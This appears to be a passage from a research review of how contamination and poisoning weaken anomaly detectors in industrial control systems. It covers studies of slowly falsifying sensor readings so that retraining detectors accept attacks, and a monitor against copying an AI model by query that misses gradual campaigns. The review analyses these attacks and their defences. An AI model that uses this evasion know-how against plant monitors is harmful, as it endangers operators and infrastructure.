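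Similarity-targeted injection was often less harmful than random injection at low budgets, probably because the records nearest the average came from only a few kinds of attack. At a 10% budget, it severely damaged neighbour-based detectors, but by then the two methods were no longer very different, since each used about 72% of the attack records available for injection.

### Stability against clean performance

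Isolation Forest was the most stable detector, losing no performance when attack records were mixed into its training data, but it was also one of the weakest. Even with clean training data, it missed about 42% of attack readings, compared with about 20% for the LSTM autoencoder. An operator who chose it to protect against contamination would miss about twice as many attack readings even if contamination never happened.

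PCA and the one-class SVM offer a compromise. They missed about 30% of attack readings when trained on clean data, but their F1 scores stayed above 0.74 in every test. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for the LSTM autoencoder.

A rough calculation shows how likely contamination has to be before PCA becomes the better choice. Suppose the training data are either clean or contain 1% random attack records, and let q be the probability of contamination. Using PCA's worst score from any test, the two detectors have the same expected F1 when

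0.881(1 − q) + 0.440q = 0.813(1 − q) + 0.768q

which gives q ≈ 0.17. With these figures, the LSTM autoencoder is better only if the operator is at least 83% sure that the training data are clean. The exact number depends heavily on the benchmark, and F1 treats a missed attack and a false alarm in a way that may not match their costs at a plant.

### Limits of the SWaT results

For the ten detectors that score single readings, Ozbek and colleagues divided the records at random into training, validation and test sets. No injected record appears in the test set, but because SWaT has one record per second, almost identical records from the same attack can end up in both the training and test sets. The benchmark therefore shows what happens when an attack continues or repeats almost exactly. The loss would probably be smaller for a different attack, especially with detectors that rely on neighbours.

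The normal data may also come from an unusually narrow period. The paper describes a pool drawn from both the normal days and the attack days, but the pool has only 449,919 records, 12% of them attacks. Row counts from Nijsse and colleagues give about 495,000 records for the normal days, which leaves about 450,000 of SWaT's 946,722 for the attack days, or roughly the size of the whole pool. This suggests that most records from the normal days were lost during preparation, and that the ten detectors learned normal operation mainly from the intervals between attacks.

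If so, the clean scores are probably too optimistic, because the tests left out the changes between the normal week and the attack days. Nijsse and colleagues found that some chemical sensors had shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between those periods. Removing these sensors and correcting a scaling error raised their own detector's F1 from 0.27 to 0.756. That gain of about 0.49 is larger than the largest drop that contamination caused in either autoencoder's score in the benchmark.

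The LSTM autoencoder has a different problem, which is that its training and test data almost certainly share attack records. Ozbek and colleagues kept the data in time order and took the test attacks from the second half of the attack period. But they drew the injected records from a random 70% of all attack records, spanning both halves, and the paper mentions no step to remove records that also appear in the test. By the paper's definition of the budget, roughly 6% of the attack readings in the test period would also be in the training data with a 1% budget, and more than 60% with 10%. Because the detector examines 30 readings at a time, about six in seven attack sequences in the test would contain a reading it had already learned as normal, even at 1%.

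The drop from 0.881 to 0.440 therefore applies to attacks that were also in the training data, and the effect on new attacks is unknown. Injecting attacks only from the first half of the period would have avoided this overlap. The injected records were also taken from scattered seconds, so the sequences built from them do not match any real half-minute of an attack. An unnoticed attack in a plant's archive would be continuous and might have a different effect.

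The stable detectors may be less safe in practice than they look in this test, because the team used clean validation data to choose a new threshold after each run. The measured losses therefore come only from changes in how the detector ranks readings. The pressure detector in the earlier example would lose nothing in this test, since engineers could use the clean labelled data to reset its limit. A plant without such data might set the threshold from the contaminated training records, and then even a detector that ranks attacks correctly could miss them.

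The attack records were not designed to exploit any particular detector, so PCA's stability here is no evidence that it would withstand a tailored attack like the one Rubinstein and colleagues simulated.

The team also tuned the detectors unequally. It tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM version, and chose among the finalists partly by their scores under 10% similarity-targeted injection. Most of the older methods kept settings close to the defaults. The neural networks still lost much of their performance, which makes it more convincing that they are sensitive to attack records in the training data. With only three seeds, the order of detectors with similar scores means little.

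### Results on network traffic

Contamination also does serious damage in studies of network traffic, but which detectors are robust differs from the SWaT results and from one study to another. The data come from simulated office networks, surveillance cameras and Internet of Things (IoT) devices. The dataset closest to industry is ToN_IoT, which includes industrial devices in a test environment. None of the datasets contains messages between controllers in a working plant.

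In an early comparison, *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues (2024) tested six neural detectors with up to 12% attack records in the training data, repeating each test 20 times. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset from a simulated corporate network, an autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.602 with clean training data to 0.422 with 5% contamination and 0.234 with 12%. Its recall fell from 60% to 27%. Many attacks in this dataset closely resemble normal traffic, which makes them hard to detect even after clean training.

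A detector's robustness could vary between datasets. One method, which learns to give common records a low "energy" score, lost 0.04 of F1 on KDDCUP, an old set of simulated military traffic. It lost 0.15 on NSL-KDD, a version of that dataset without the duplicate records. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018 it lost only 0.01, but its clean score was just 0.33, so it had little room to fall. This result resembles that of Isolation Forest on SWaT, though Isolation Forest was a much better detector to begin with.

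A lower F1 can reflect more false alarms rather than more missed attacks. On KDDCUP, the energy-based detector still caught 99% of attack records at 12% contamination, but the share of its alerts that were correct fell from 94% to 87%. Operators would notice the extra false alarms. The autoencoder's loss of recall on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is more dangerous because operators would see no sign of the attacks it missed.

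In November 2026, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues reported in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that contamination affected some standard detectors more than advanced neural ones. This fits the collapse of the local outlier factor on SWaT. But they also count Isolation Forest and the basic autoencoder as standard, and both behaved very differently from the local outlier factor on SWaT, so a method's age is a poor guide to its robustness.

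Madani and Valjic (2018), in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, found that an autoencoder remained more stable than PCA on NSL-KDD. Madani later co-authored the SWaT benchmark, in which PCA was more stable.

The experiments differed in how attacks entered the training data. In 2018 each detector selected its own new training data, so any attack it missed could contaminate the next version. The autoencoder started out more than 15% more accurate than PCA, and Madani reported in the abstract that it kept the contamination just below 2%. On SWaT, every detector received the same amount of contamination, regardless of how many attacks it would have kept out. An accurate detector can therefore do better in a system where it filters its own data, even if it is fragile once contaminated.

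### Detectors trained jointly across sites

In federated learning, several plants can train a shared detector without exchanging their readings. Each plant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only its weight changes to a coordinator, which combines them and returns the result for another round. The coordinator never sees the training data, so it cannot check them for attacks.

Averaging over many sites might dilute contamination at a few of them. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) tested this with 100 simulated sites. Attacks made up 10% of all training records and were concentrated in about 20 sites, where they were half of the data. The detector was a neural network that learns to place normal records close together and flags those that fall far from the centre. The table shows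 average F1 scores over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Clean data, trained centrally | 10% attacks, trained centrally | 10% attacks, trained jointly | 10% attacks, trained jointly without suspicious sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToN_IoT | 0.973 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.969 |
| NF-UQ-NIDS | 0.831 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.838 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.876 | 0.590 | 0.630 | 0.823 |

Joint training alone improved results a little on two datasets and made them slightly worse on the third, so dilution is not a dependable protection. The large improvement came from leaving out the group of sites whose models differed most from the shared one.

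Kamiguchi and Nishio tested that method under favourable conditions. They drew every site's normal records from the same pool, so the clean sites produced similar models and the contaminated ones stood out. Real plants have different equipment and set points, so a clean plant with an unusual process might look suspicious too. The reported scores also come from the best point in each training run, which the researchers could identify only with the labelled test data. The centrally trained detector's performance often peaked and then declined, and a plant would have no way of knowing when to stop training.

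Nijsse and colleagues tested joint training on physical process data and targeted particular attacks. They divided SWaT's normal recording into ten periods and treated each as a separate site. Three malicious sites replaced a quarter of their records with recordings of chosen attacks, and repeated the attack records during training until these made up half of each batch. The shared detector was an autoencoder with a threshold set on clean data.

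On average over 20 seeds, recall on the chosen attacks fell from 19.8% to 13.3%, a loss of about a third. Recall on other attacks hardly changed, going from 71.5% to 71.1%. Overall F1 went from 0.771 to 0.773, so an operator who monitored only F1 would have seen no sign of the poisoning. The result varied a good deal between runs. Recall on the chosen attacks fell by at least one percentage point in 11 of the 20 runs, and the average loss in those 11 was 11.7 points.

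This is consistent with the large drops in F1 that Ozbek and colleagues measured, because their random injection included records from across the attack period and so weakened detection of many attacks at once. An attacker who wants to hide only one or two attacks has no reason to contaminate the data so broadly. Seven honest sites also kept the rest of the shared model largely intact.

The coordinator can also limit the effect of extreme values when it combines the sites' changes. Nijsse and colleagues used the median of the changes instead of the average, but several kinds of false data still reduced recall on the chosen attacks by 4 to 6 points, compared with 6 to 9 for the average. A model trained on false readings may not look extreme, especially if the honest sites already differ from one another.

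The same kind of poisoning had almost no effect on WADI, a water distribution test plant. In three runs, recall on the chosen attacks never fell by as much as a percentage point. The malicious sites replaced only 10% of their records there, and the detector's F1 was only 0.26 even after clean training.

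## Experiments with detectors that keep retraining

Detectors that retrain on recent data usually leave out anything that raised an alert. This rule limits how far a false reading can depart from the baseline at any one time, but it doesn't limit the total change, because the baseline moves a little at each retraining and the limit moves with it. Someone who controls a sensor can therefore make its readings slightly wrong, wait until the detector has learned them, and then make them slightly more wrong.

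Suppose the pressure sensor from the earlier example has a baseline of 50, the detector accepts any reading within 6 units of it, and each retraining moves the baseline one fifth of the way towards the latest false readings. An attacker who keeps those readings just inside the upper limit raises the baseline by 1.2 units each time. After five retrainings, the baseline is 56 and the detector accepts a reading of 62, although none of the false readings raised an alert.

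The shift may expose the attacker. The detector now flags readings below 50, so about half of the sensor's normal readings will trigger false alarms once the falsification stops. A detector with a single expected value and a limit of 6 units cannot accept two values more than 12 units apart at the same time, so an attacker cannot hide a much larger attack without causing alarms during normal operation. By contrast, the value an autoencoder expects depends on the readings it receives, so it may learn to reproduce both the normal value and the false one.

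Concept drift makes slow falsification harder to recognise. For example, a greenhouse detector has to retrain as the plants grow and the seasons change, and *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) warns that a malicious change could be mistaken for these normal changes. That warning comes from a threat analysis, while the main experiments on industrial detectors are in three papers that Moshe Kravchik of Ben-Gurion University and several co-authors published between 2020 and 2022.

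### The attacker in the experiments

In all three papers, the attacker controls one sensor, and the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. The attacker cannot enter the protected network between the PLC and the supervisory computer. Kravchik and his co-authors consider this setup more realistic than the one in earlier studies of evasion, where the attacker could send one value to the PLC and another to the detector. They also argue that spare sensors protect against faults but not against a deliberate attack, because the spares are in the same location and often come from the same supplier.

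The researchers gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detector, including its settings and retraining schedule. They justified this by noting that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial plants. An attack counted as hidden only if the detector accepted the attack and all the poison that prepared it, and raised no false alarms on normal data.

The detector was a small autoencoder. In each test it monitored only two to four related signals, whereas SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators.

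### Why the conclusions changed between 2020 and 2021

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, concluded that detectors that keep retraining "cannot easily be manipulated". On artificial signals, hiding a moderate attack could take more poisoned data than there was training data, and the amount needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. They then tried to hide ten SWaT attacks that falsify a sensor, but could not hide any of them at full size.

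After shrinking the attacks, the researchers could hide four of them, at between about a third and 70% of their original size. One of the four needed no poison because the detector already missed the smaller version, an ordinary false negative. After halving the detector's threshold, they could no longer hide this attack. Letting the detector monitor two more related signals was enough to stop them from hiding the other three.

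A year later, Kravchik and colleagues tested seven SWaT attacks, all involving tank levels, with two methods of calculating the poison and four versions of the detector. They reported that at least one method hid six of the seven attacks from every version, and for two of those six the threshold was only half the standard one. The seventh, a gradual change in a level reading, was easy to hide at the standard threshold, but at half that threshold they could hide it only from the version that examined the fewest readings at a time.

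The results differ partly because the attacks had changed. The 2020 tests used values recorded during the SWaT attacks, and most were far outside the range in the training data. One false tank level exceeded the normal maximum by about 80% of the sensor's normal range, and two attacks on a flow meter were much more extreme. The 2021 paper leaves out the flow attacks. For the level attacks, the team did not know the true levels behind the recorded false ones, so it recreated the attacks by altering normal training data by at most the width of the sensor's normal range. The recreated data apparently left out the plant's reaction to the false level, such as a pump switching off, which could have revealed the attack.

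The retraining procedure also changed. In 2020 the pair added each new piece of poison to the existing training data. In 2021 the team combined it with only the most recent part of that data, so the poison probably made up a larger share. This agrees with Kloft and Laskov's calculation that a baseline moves further when the detector discards old records. In both years, the researchers also tried mixing old and new data at random, which required more poison but did not change their overall findings.

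Monitoring more signals was less reliable than the 2020 results suggested. For two attacks on SWaT's first tank, the detector monitored the same four signals in both papers. Monitoring them prevented even the reduced attacks in 2020, but not the recreated ones in 2021. The researchers did not vary the attack data and the training procedure separately, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

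The 2021 paper still describes the detectors as having "a certain inherent robustness". In some tests on artificial signals, the attacker needed more than 100 stretches of poison against a training set only ten stretches long. The team found that, given unlimited time, its methods could make the detector accept almost any attack within the network's output range, but it expected such long campaigns to fail in practice because normal drift would undo the poison and operators would have more time to notice it.

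### Attacks on a simulated chemical plant

The SWaT tests used recorded data, which cannot react to a false reading as a working plant would. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore moved to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a standard benchmark in control engineering. It turns four gases into two liquid products and has 41 measurements and 12 adjustable controls. If a pressure, level or temperature exceeds its safety limit, the plant shuts down.

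The team designed four attacks, each of which falsified one sensor's readings to cause such a shutdown. To make the cause hard to trace, it looked for attacks in which the limit was exceeded elsewhere in the plant and only after the falsification had ended. The table shows how many alerts the detector raised during each attack after clean training and after poisoning.

| Attack | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Stretches of poison used |
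|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The total fell from 831 alerts to 7, all of them immediately before the shutdown and too late to help an operator. (The 7 has a footnote mark in the paper's table and is easy to misread as 71.) The detector had therefore become almost useless against these four attacks, even though it examined 20 readings at a time, which had made poisoning harder on SWaT.

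The attacks required extensive preparation. The plant's controllers corrected small and medium disturbances, and large ones immediately set off the safety alarms, so the researchers had to search for attacks between these extremes. The same attack could cause a shutdown at one moment and fail at another, depending on the state of the whole plant. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict how the plant would respond to false readings and another to predict whether it would shut down. They evaluated the shutdown model on between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases for each attack.

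The poison also disturbed the plant. When the researchers predicted the plant's response badly, the detector flagged the poison. In tests of one attack, shutdowns became more frequent after poisoning, and smaller falsifications were enough to cause them. A real attacker would therefore risk shutting the plant down and prompting an investigation before the main attack. One of the team's two methods of calculating poison had worked on recorded signals from the same process, but was too unpredictable for the team to use on the running simulation. Success on recorded data, including the SWaT results from 2021, is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a plant that responds to the poison.

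The experiment also favored the attacker because the researchers practiced on the same simulator that they later attacked, which gave them a perfect copy of the target. An outsider would have to build an accurate model of a real plant or test disturbances on the plant itself, where staff might notice them. The detector also monitored only three or four of more than 50 signals in each attack. The paper reports one outcome per attack rather than a success rate over repeated runs.

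Poisoning did not disable the plant's safety limits. The attacks were designed to trigger a protective shutdown, and the modelled damage was lost production. An attack meant to break equipment would also have to get past those limits or stay within them, which the experiment did not test.

The same paper extends the tests on recorded data to two water distribution systems, the simulated network in the BATADAL dataset and the test plant WADI. For each system, at least one poisoning method could hide the chosen attack from every version of the detector. Nijsse and colleagues later poisoned a shared detector for WADI with recorded attacks and found almost no effect. The attacker in the 2022 paper had several advantages over theirs, including full knowledge of the detector, poison made for that detector, and only three of WADI's roughly 126 signals to deal with.

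### Poison made for a different detector

The assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector is the one most likely to fail in practice, so Kravchik and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the detector. They used artificial signals and changed one aspect of the detector at a time.

The first change was to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. The paper's table shows 16 settings in which poison worked on the original detector. In 13 of these (81%) it also worked with one alternative optimiser, and in nine (56%) with another. The text of the paper gives lower rates, 40% and 28%. These come from dividing the same counts by 32, apparently because each original success was counted twice. Not knowing the optimiser therefore hinders an attacker less than the published percentages suggest.

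The team next varied the input window, the number of consecutive readings that the autoencoder reconstructs together. Poison that succeeded against a short window also worked on detectors with longer windows in 18 of 20 cases, but poison that succeeded against a long window worked on detectors with shorter ones in only 3 of 16. These tests were easier than a real attack, because the team added all the poison to the training data at once and did not check whether the second detector would have flagged any of it.

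Poison made for an autoencoder failed to hide the attack in all 70 configurations when the defender used a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the signals. Some of the 70 would probably have failed anyway, because they include poison that had not worked on the autoencoder. The poison reduced the convolutional network's error on the attack by about as much as it reduced the autoencoder's, but the error stayed above the threshold. More poison or a higher threshold might have changed the result.

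Keeping the type of detector secret could therefore help an operator, but this protection is fragile because a supplier or an intruder in the plant's systems may know which product the plant uses. The researchers also tested only one pair of network types and did not try to make poison that would work on both.

### Lower thresholds, longer windows and paired detectors

The 2021 and 2022 papers test the same three countermeasures. All the tests used recorded or artificial data, so they don't show how the countermeasures would perform on the simulated chemical plant.

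Lowering the threshold on SWaT forced the attacker to use more poison, and below a certain threshold the team could no longer hide the attack. In the pressure example, lowering the limit from 6 units to 3 would have a similar effect. Each step of the falsification would have to be half as large, and the detector could not accept two values more than 6 units apart.

Lowering the threshold usually causes more false alarms, but Kravchik and colleagues report that on SWaT they could cut the threshold to a quarter of its standard value without causing any. The false-alarm rates that Shi and colleagues measured on SWaT suggest that this may not hold once a plant's behavior drifts. An operator with many false alarms would want to raise the threshold, which would also make poisoning easier.

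A longer input window, which is separate from the alert window described earlier, also made attacks harder to hide. When the team increased it from 2 readings to 30, one of its methods needed 15 stretches of poison instead of one to hide one SWaT attack, and 32 instead of one to hide another. However, only one of the seven attacks became impossible to hide with either method, and that was at the lower threshold.

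Longer windows made ordinary detection only slightly worse. The average F1 score across all SWaT attacks was 0.846 when the detector examined single readings and between 0.824 and 0.831 with windows of 10 to 40. The transfer tests leave some doubt about why longer windows help against poisoning, since poison made for short windows nearly always worked on long ones. Longer windows may help because the detector is better at catching the poison before it enters the training data, a step that those tests skipped.

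The third countermeasure runs two detectors in parallel, one with a short input window and one with a long one, and raises an alert if either of them does. On artificial signals, the attacker had to poison both:

| Size of the attack | Poison needed, short window only | Poison needed, long window only | Poison needed, both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 5 stretches | 3 stretches | 12 stretches |
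| Larger | 8 stretches | 5 stretches | 62 stretches |

The pair of detectors slowed the attacker but did not stop the attack. The larger attack needed nearly eight times as much poison against the pair as against the more resistant detector alone, which would give operators more time to notice something wrong. Running two detectors takes more computing, and because either can raise an alert, the pair will produce at least as many false alarms as each detector alone. The papers give no false-alarm figures for the pair.

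Both detectors in the pair were autoencoders. Given the 70 failed transfers, pairing an autoencoder with a convolutional network might work better, at least against an attacker who knows about only one of them. Neither paper tests this combination.

### Attempts to repeat the results

*Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate test of backdoors, in which an autoencoder's average recall on BATADAL's 14 attacks fell from 0.58 to 0.19.

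The team also tried to reproduce Kravchik's poisoning on BATADAL but could not get comparable results. The team suspects that the original success depended on artificially produced attack data. Kravchik's SWaT attacks were artificial in this sense, so the failure is a reason for caution about the results on recorded data. It is less relevant to the chemical plant results, because the simulator generated the plant's response.

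Walita and colleagues also question whether an attacker would know enough to prepare the poison, which requires predicting what the sensors will show during the planned attack. Running the attack in advance would probably set off the detector, and building an accurate simulation of an industrial process is still a research problem. The effort required for the Tennessee Eastman experiment supports this criticism.

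Walita's team could not reproduce the results on BATADAL, so it used Kravchik's own code and SWaT data to test whether poison made for one attack also hides others. For each of the seven attacks, the team trained a detector on that attack's poison and tested it on the other six. The detector raised no alerts in 26 of the 42 combinations and flagged the whole attack in the other 16.

Of the 26 combinations in which poison made for one attack also hid another, 12 involve at least one of two gradual attacks that were already easy to hide. Among the other five attacks, this happened in 14 of 20 combinations. Poison made for attacks that reported a falsely high level hid every other attack in the set, while poison made for either gradual attack hid only the other gradual attack.

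Walita and colleagues present this as a weakness of poisoning, because the attacker cannot count on hiding an attack that the poison was not made for. For the operator, one successful campaign may cause the detector to miss several kinds of attack. But missing several kinds also makes the problem easier to find. An engineer who tests the retrained detector on a set of known attacks has a reasonable chance of including one that it now misses, even without knowing which attack the poison was meant to hide.

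Few others have studied this form of poisoning in industrial plants. In their August 2026 review of earlier work, Ozbek and colleagues discuss only the 2021 and 2022 papers on industrial detectors that keep retraining. They add that such studies do not fully describe how contamination affects detectors built from archived data. Their own benchmark measured the effect of attack records already in the training data, whereas Kravchik's attacker first had to get false readings past the detector.

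### Evidence from other fields

The clearest recent demonstration of a gradual attack comes from outside industry. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for groups of accounts working together to copy an AI model by querying it. The monitor calibrates itself on data from recent weeks, much as an industrial detector retrains on recent operation. It caught a campaign that began abruptly 95% of the time. When the same campaign grew steadily over the eight-week calibration period, the monitor caught it only 12% of the time, even though it had by then reached the same size.

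Some intrusion detectors store past examples and reuse them at each update so that they can still detect earlier attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corrupted example in this store affects every later update. Keeping old data can slow changes to the baseline, but it also preserves any poisoned data already stored.

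Some systems use a separate drift detector to tell when the data have changed, and an attacker might target that too. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently on the drift detectors that support them. A plant that retrains its anomaly detector only when a drift detector reports a change would therefore need to test both detectors, since results for one do not predict how the other will behave.

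Many standard defences against poisoning assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) concludes that most of them are therefore unsuited to models that learn in successive stages. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that one defence, which checks stages of training against each other, lets the model converge despite poisoning if the number of poisoned stages grows more slowly than the total number of stages. Someone who controls a plant's sensor for months could poison nearly every retraining, so this guarantee would not apply.

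A fixed baseline is the most direct way to stop gradual poisoning. In the study of query monitoring, using a reference frozen from early weeks raised the monitor's detection rate for the gradual campaign from 12% to 44%, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. But on later weeks that were not used to design it, the frozen reference sharply reduced the detection rate of every detector in the study.

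## Equipment faults learned as normal

Wear can shift a detector's baseline much as an attacker can by slowly falsifying data. A bearing that gets slightly rougher each week never differs much from its recent past, so a detector that retrains on recent data may classify every stage of the damage as normal. A fault can also be in the training data from the start if the machine was already worn when engineers recorded its normal operation.

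### How faults get into the data

Engineers seldom know exactly when a machine stopped being healthy. *TPA-AD* (2026) tested a detector on bearings that had run until they failed, using the first 30 recordings of most bearings as the healthy baseline. For one bearing it used only 23, because damage began earlier. With the usual 30, up to seven recordings, or 23% of the baseline, could have come from a damaged bearing. This adjustment was possible because the data covered the bearing's whole life, whereas a plant that installs a detector on a ten-year-old pump has no such record.

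*Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the developers of a wind turbine monitor had earlier used an autoencoder that relied on most of the data being normal, which they could not verify when the project began.

Some training periods almost certainly include wear. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) trained a detector on the first 85% of each simulated aircraft engine's life and tested it on the last 10%. The detector caught most of the late faults. But its baseline includes whatever wear built up over the first 85%, and the test doesn't show whether the detector would flag that wear in another engine.

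Maintenance records only partly help engineers remove faults from training data. In *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, Sun, Ammann and colleagues (2024) warn that operators may report a fault late, that the fault often starts long before the failure, and that a machine may not return to normal immediately after a repair. They therefore left out two months of data around each reported fault. An engineer who deletes only the days in the maintenance log would probably leave data from the early stages of the fault in the training set.

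A sensor that slowly loses calibration is harder to spot, because the control system can hide the error. Suppose the pressure sensor from the earlier example drifts until it reads 6 units too low. The PLC keeps the reading at 50, so the true pressure rises to 56 while the historian still records 50. Other signals, such as a valve position or a flow, may shift as the PLC compensates, but after the next retraining the detector will treat those shifted values as normal too.

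### A bearing through six retraining rounds

Suppose a pump bearing vibrates at 2 millimetres per second when healthy, and damage increases the vibration by 15% a month. The detector raises an alert when a month's average is more than 25% above the baseline. At the end of each month it retrains on that month's data, leaving out anything it flagged.

| Month | Vibration (mm/s) | Baseline from the previous month | Excess over that baseline | Excess over the original baseline |
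|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 15% | 32% |
| 3 | 3.04 | 2.65 | 15% | 52% |
| 4 | 3.50 | 3.04 | 15% | 75% |
| 5 | 4.02 | 3.50 | 15% | 101% |
| 6 | 4.63 | 4.02 | 15% | 131% |

The vibration more than doubles without an alert. A detector that kept the original baseline would have raised one in month 2.

Whether the detector notices the damage depends on how fast the damage grows and how old the baseline is. If vibration grows by a share g each month, the baseline is k months old and the alert limit is a share L above it, the detector stays silent as long as

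(1 + g)^k ≤ 1 + L

With g = 15% and L = 25%, a baseline must be more than 1.6 months old to reveal the fault. If the damage grows by only 5% a month, the baseline must be more than 4.6 months old. However, an older baseline causes more false alarms from concept drift.

Replacing the bearing brings vibration back down to 2, but the detector has just retrained on 4.63 and will accept anything up to 5.78. Until the next retraining, the new bearing's vibration could almost triple without an alert. Tveten and Stakkeland (2024) describe a similar effect, which they call blinding, in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*. If new fans cool a motor better, the detector's predicted temperature will be too high, and it may miss overheating.

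In the data used for *TPA-AD*, some bearings deteriorated gradually, while others stayed stable for a long time and then got worse sharply. The retrained detector would probably flag the sharp change, though perhaps too late for a planned repair.

A detector can come to treat a fault as normal even if nobody retrains the model. Some systems recalculate the alert threshold from recent errors. *Detection of Anomalies and Faults in Industrial IoT Systems by Data Mining* (2020), a study of a water purification system, warns that such a threshold quickly adapts to a fault if it is based on too few readings. Witulska and colleagues recommend suspending alerts when operating conditions change and retraining on data from the new conditions, but a fault can also cause a lasting change in the data, and retraining could then teach the model to treat the fault as normal.

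### Experiments on pumps, motors and machine sounds

*Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) points out that experiments with real faults are difficult to run because maintenance usually prevents serious failures, which leaves most machines with few labelled examples. The most direct evidence comes from Sun's team, which trained an autoencoder on one of five industrial pumps at two sites and adapted it to the other four with a few months of normal data from each. The team then checked whether the model gave any warning in the 14 days before seven reported seal faults.

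| Method | Seal faults with early warning (of 7) | False-alarm rate on the pump with most false alarms before adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3 | 15% |
| Continuous adaptation to all signals (AdaBN) | 1 | 3% |
| Adaptation that also uses the first pump's data (MMD) | 3 | 5% |
| Adaptation to operating conditions only | 7 | 2% |

AdaBN continually recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to scale its internal signals. This reduced false alarms, but the detector missed two faults that it caught without adaptation. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to the network fitting the faulty data. The fault data came from ordinary operation, so the contamination was accidental and the proportion of contaminated data is unknown.

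There were only seven faults, so the difference between one warning and three is weak evidence. The team also writes that every method caught one of the two disputed leaks, but its table and a later sentence show that AdaBN missed it.

The team's own method, the most successful, adapts to signals such as pump speed and flow but not to the pressure and temperature of the seals. It gave only one day's warning of two of the faults, and its false-alarm rate reached 7% on one pump. It could also learn other kinds of damage as normal, because it adapts to flow and shaft power, and wear inside the pump can change both.

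Tveten and Stakkeland found that a detector can adapt without hiding faults if it adapts slowly enough. They used data from 45 ship propulsion motors and inserted 1,000 simulated overheating faults in each of three scenarios. Their detectors adapted to lasting changes in temperature but left the most recent data out of the adjustment, so that a fault in progress would not affect it.

After maintenance lowered the motors' normal temperature, recall was 97% with adaptation and 93% without it. When the researchers reversed the change, so that the motors ran hotter, recall was 90% with adaptation and 94% without it. But the detector without adaptation raised 189 false alarms, while the two adaptive versions raised 4 and 10.

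This safeguard depends on faults being much shorter than normal changes. The simulated motors overheated within about two hours, and the researchers counted a change as drift only if it lasted more than a day. A bearing that wears out over months would therefore look like drift.

Unlike the two experiments above, *Serial-OE* (2025) controlled the share of fault data in the training set. It used recordings of fans, pumps, valves, slide rails and two kinds of toy machine. To imitate accidental contamination, the researchers mixed between 1 and 32 faulty recordings (0.1% to 3.2%) into about 1,000 normal ones per machine. Every detector got worse as the share increased.

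When the training data included eight faulty recordings labelled as normal, the researchers' method fell to about the level of a competing one. On clean data the two had scored 93.5 and 89.4 on a scale based on AUC, so the loss was probably about four points. The researchers do not report recall, so the number of additional missed faults is unknown. They estimate that training on the same eight recordings as labelled faults would have raised the score by nearly five points.

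The method that trained a separate model for each machine declined fastest. Models that covered several machines were more stable, perhaps because one machine's faulty recordings had less influence on them. Most plants may be closer to the less stable, one-model-per-machine setup, since *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer* describes it as the usual approach in research.

*A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber, 2023) compared training on clean and contaminated data for both sudden machine faults and gradual engine wear. It concluded that good detection with significant contamination required removing suspect records before training. Its method for finding those records assumes that most of the data are normal. That assumption fails if a pump was already worn when recording began, because every record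 contains the wear. Adding a few per cent of faults to good data doesn't reproduce this situation.

### Faults that resemble attacks

A leak lowers the pressure in a pipe whether a joint has failed or an attacker has opened a valve. In *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) show pressure readings from a water distribution test plant during a leakage attack and a similar fault, and report that a statistical detector could not tell the two events apart. Of the 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers they interviewed, 18 had no method for distinguishing attacks from faults and knew of no reliable one.

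Ahmed and colleagues suggest that timing could help distinguish faults from attacks, because faults tend to be abrupt and brief while attackers need longer to do serious damage. This may work for a sensor that suddenly fails, but a worn bearing can deteriorate for longer than most attacks last.

Network data and software logs are better than physical measurements for telling faults from cyberattacks. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* that physical measurements alone are too noisy and contain too few examples of failures to separate the two reliably. For systems such as rooftop solar panels and batteries, they trace how a suspect measurement passed through the control software and compare that path with logged events. They demonstrated the method on five cases, including one that explored how it could reach the wrong conclusion.

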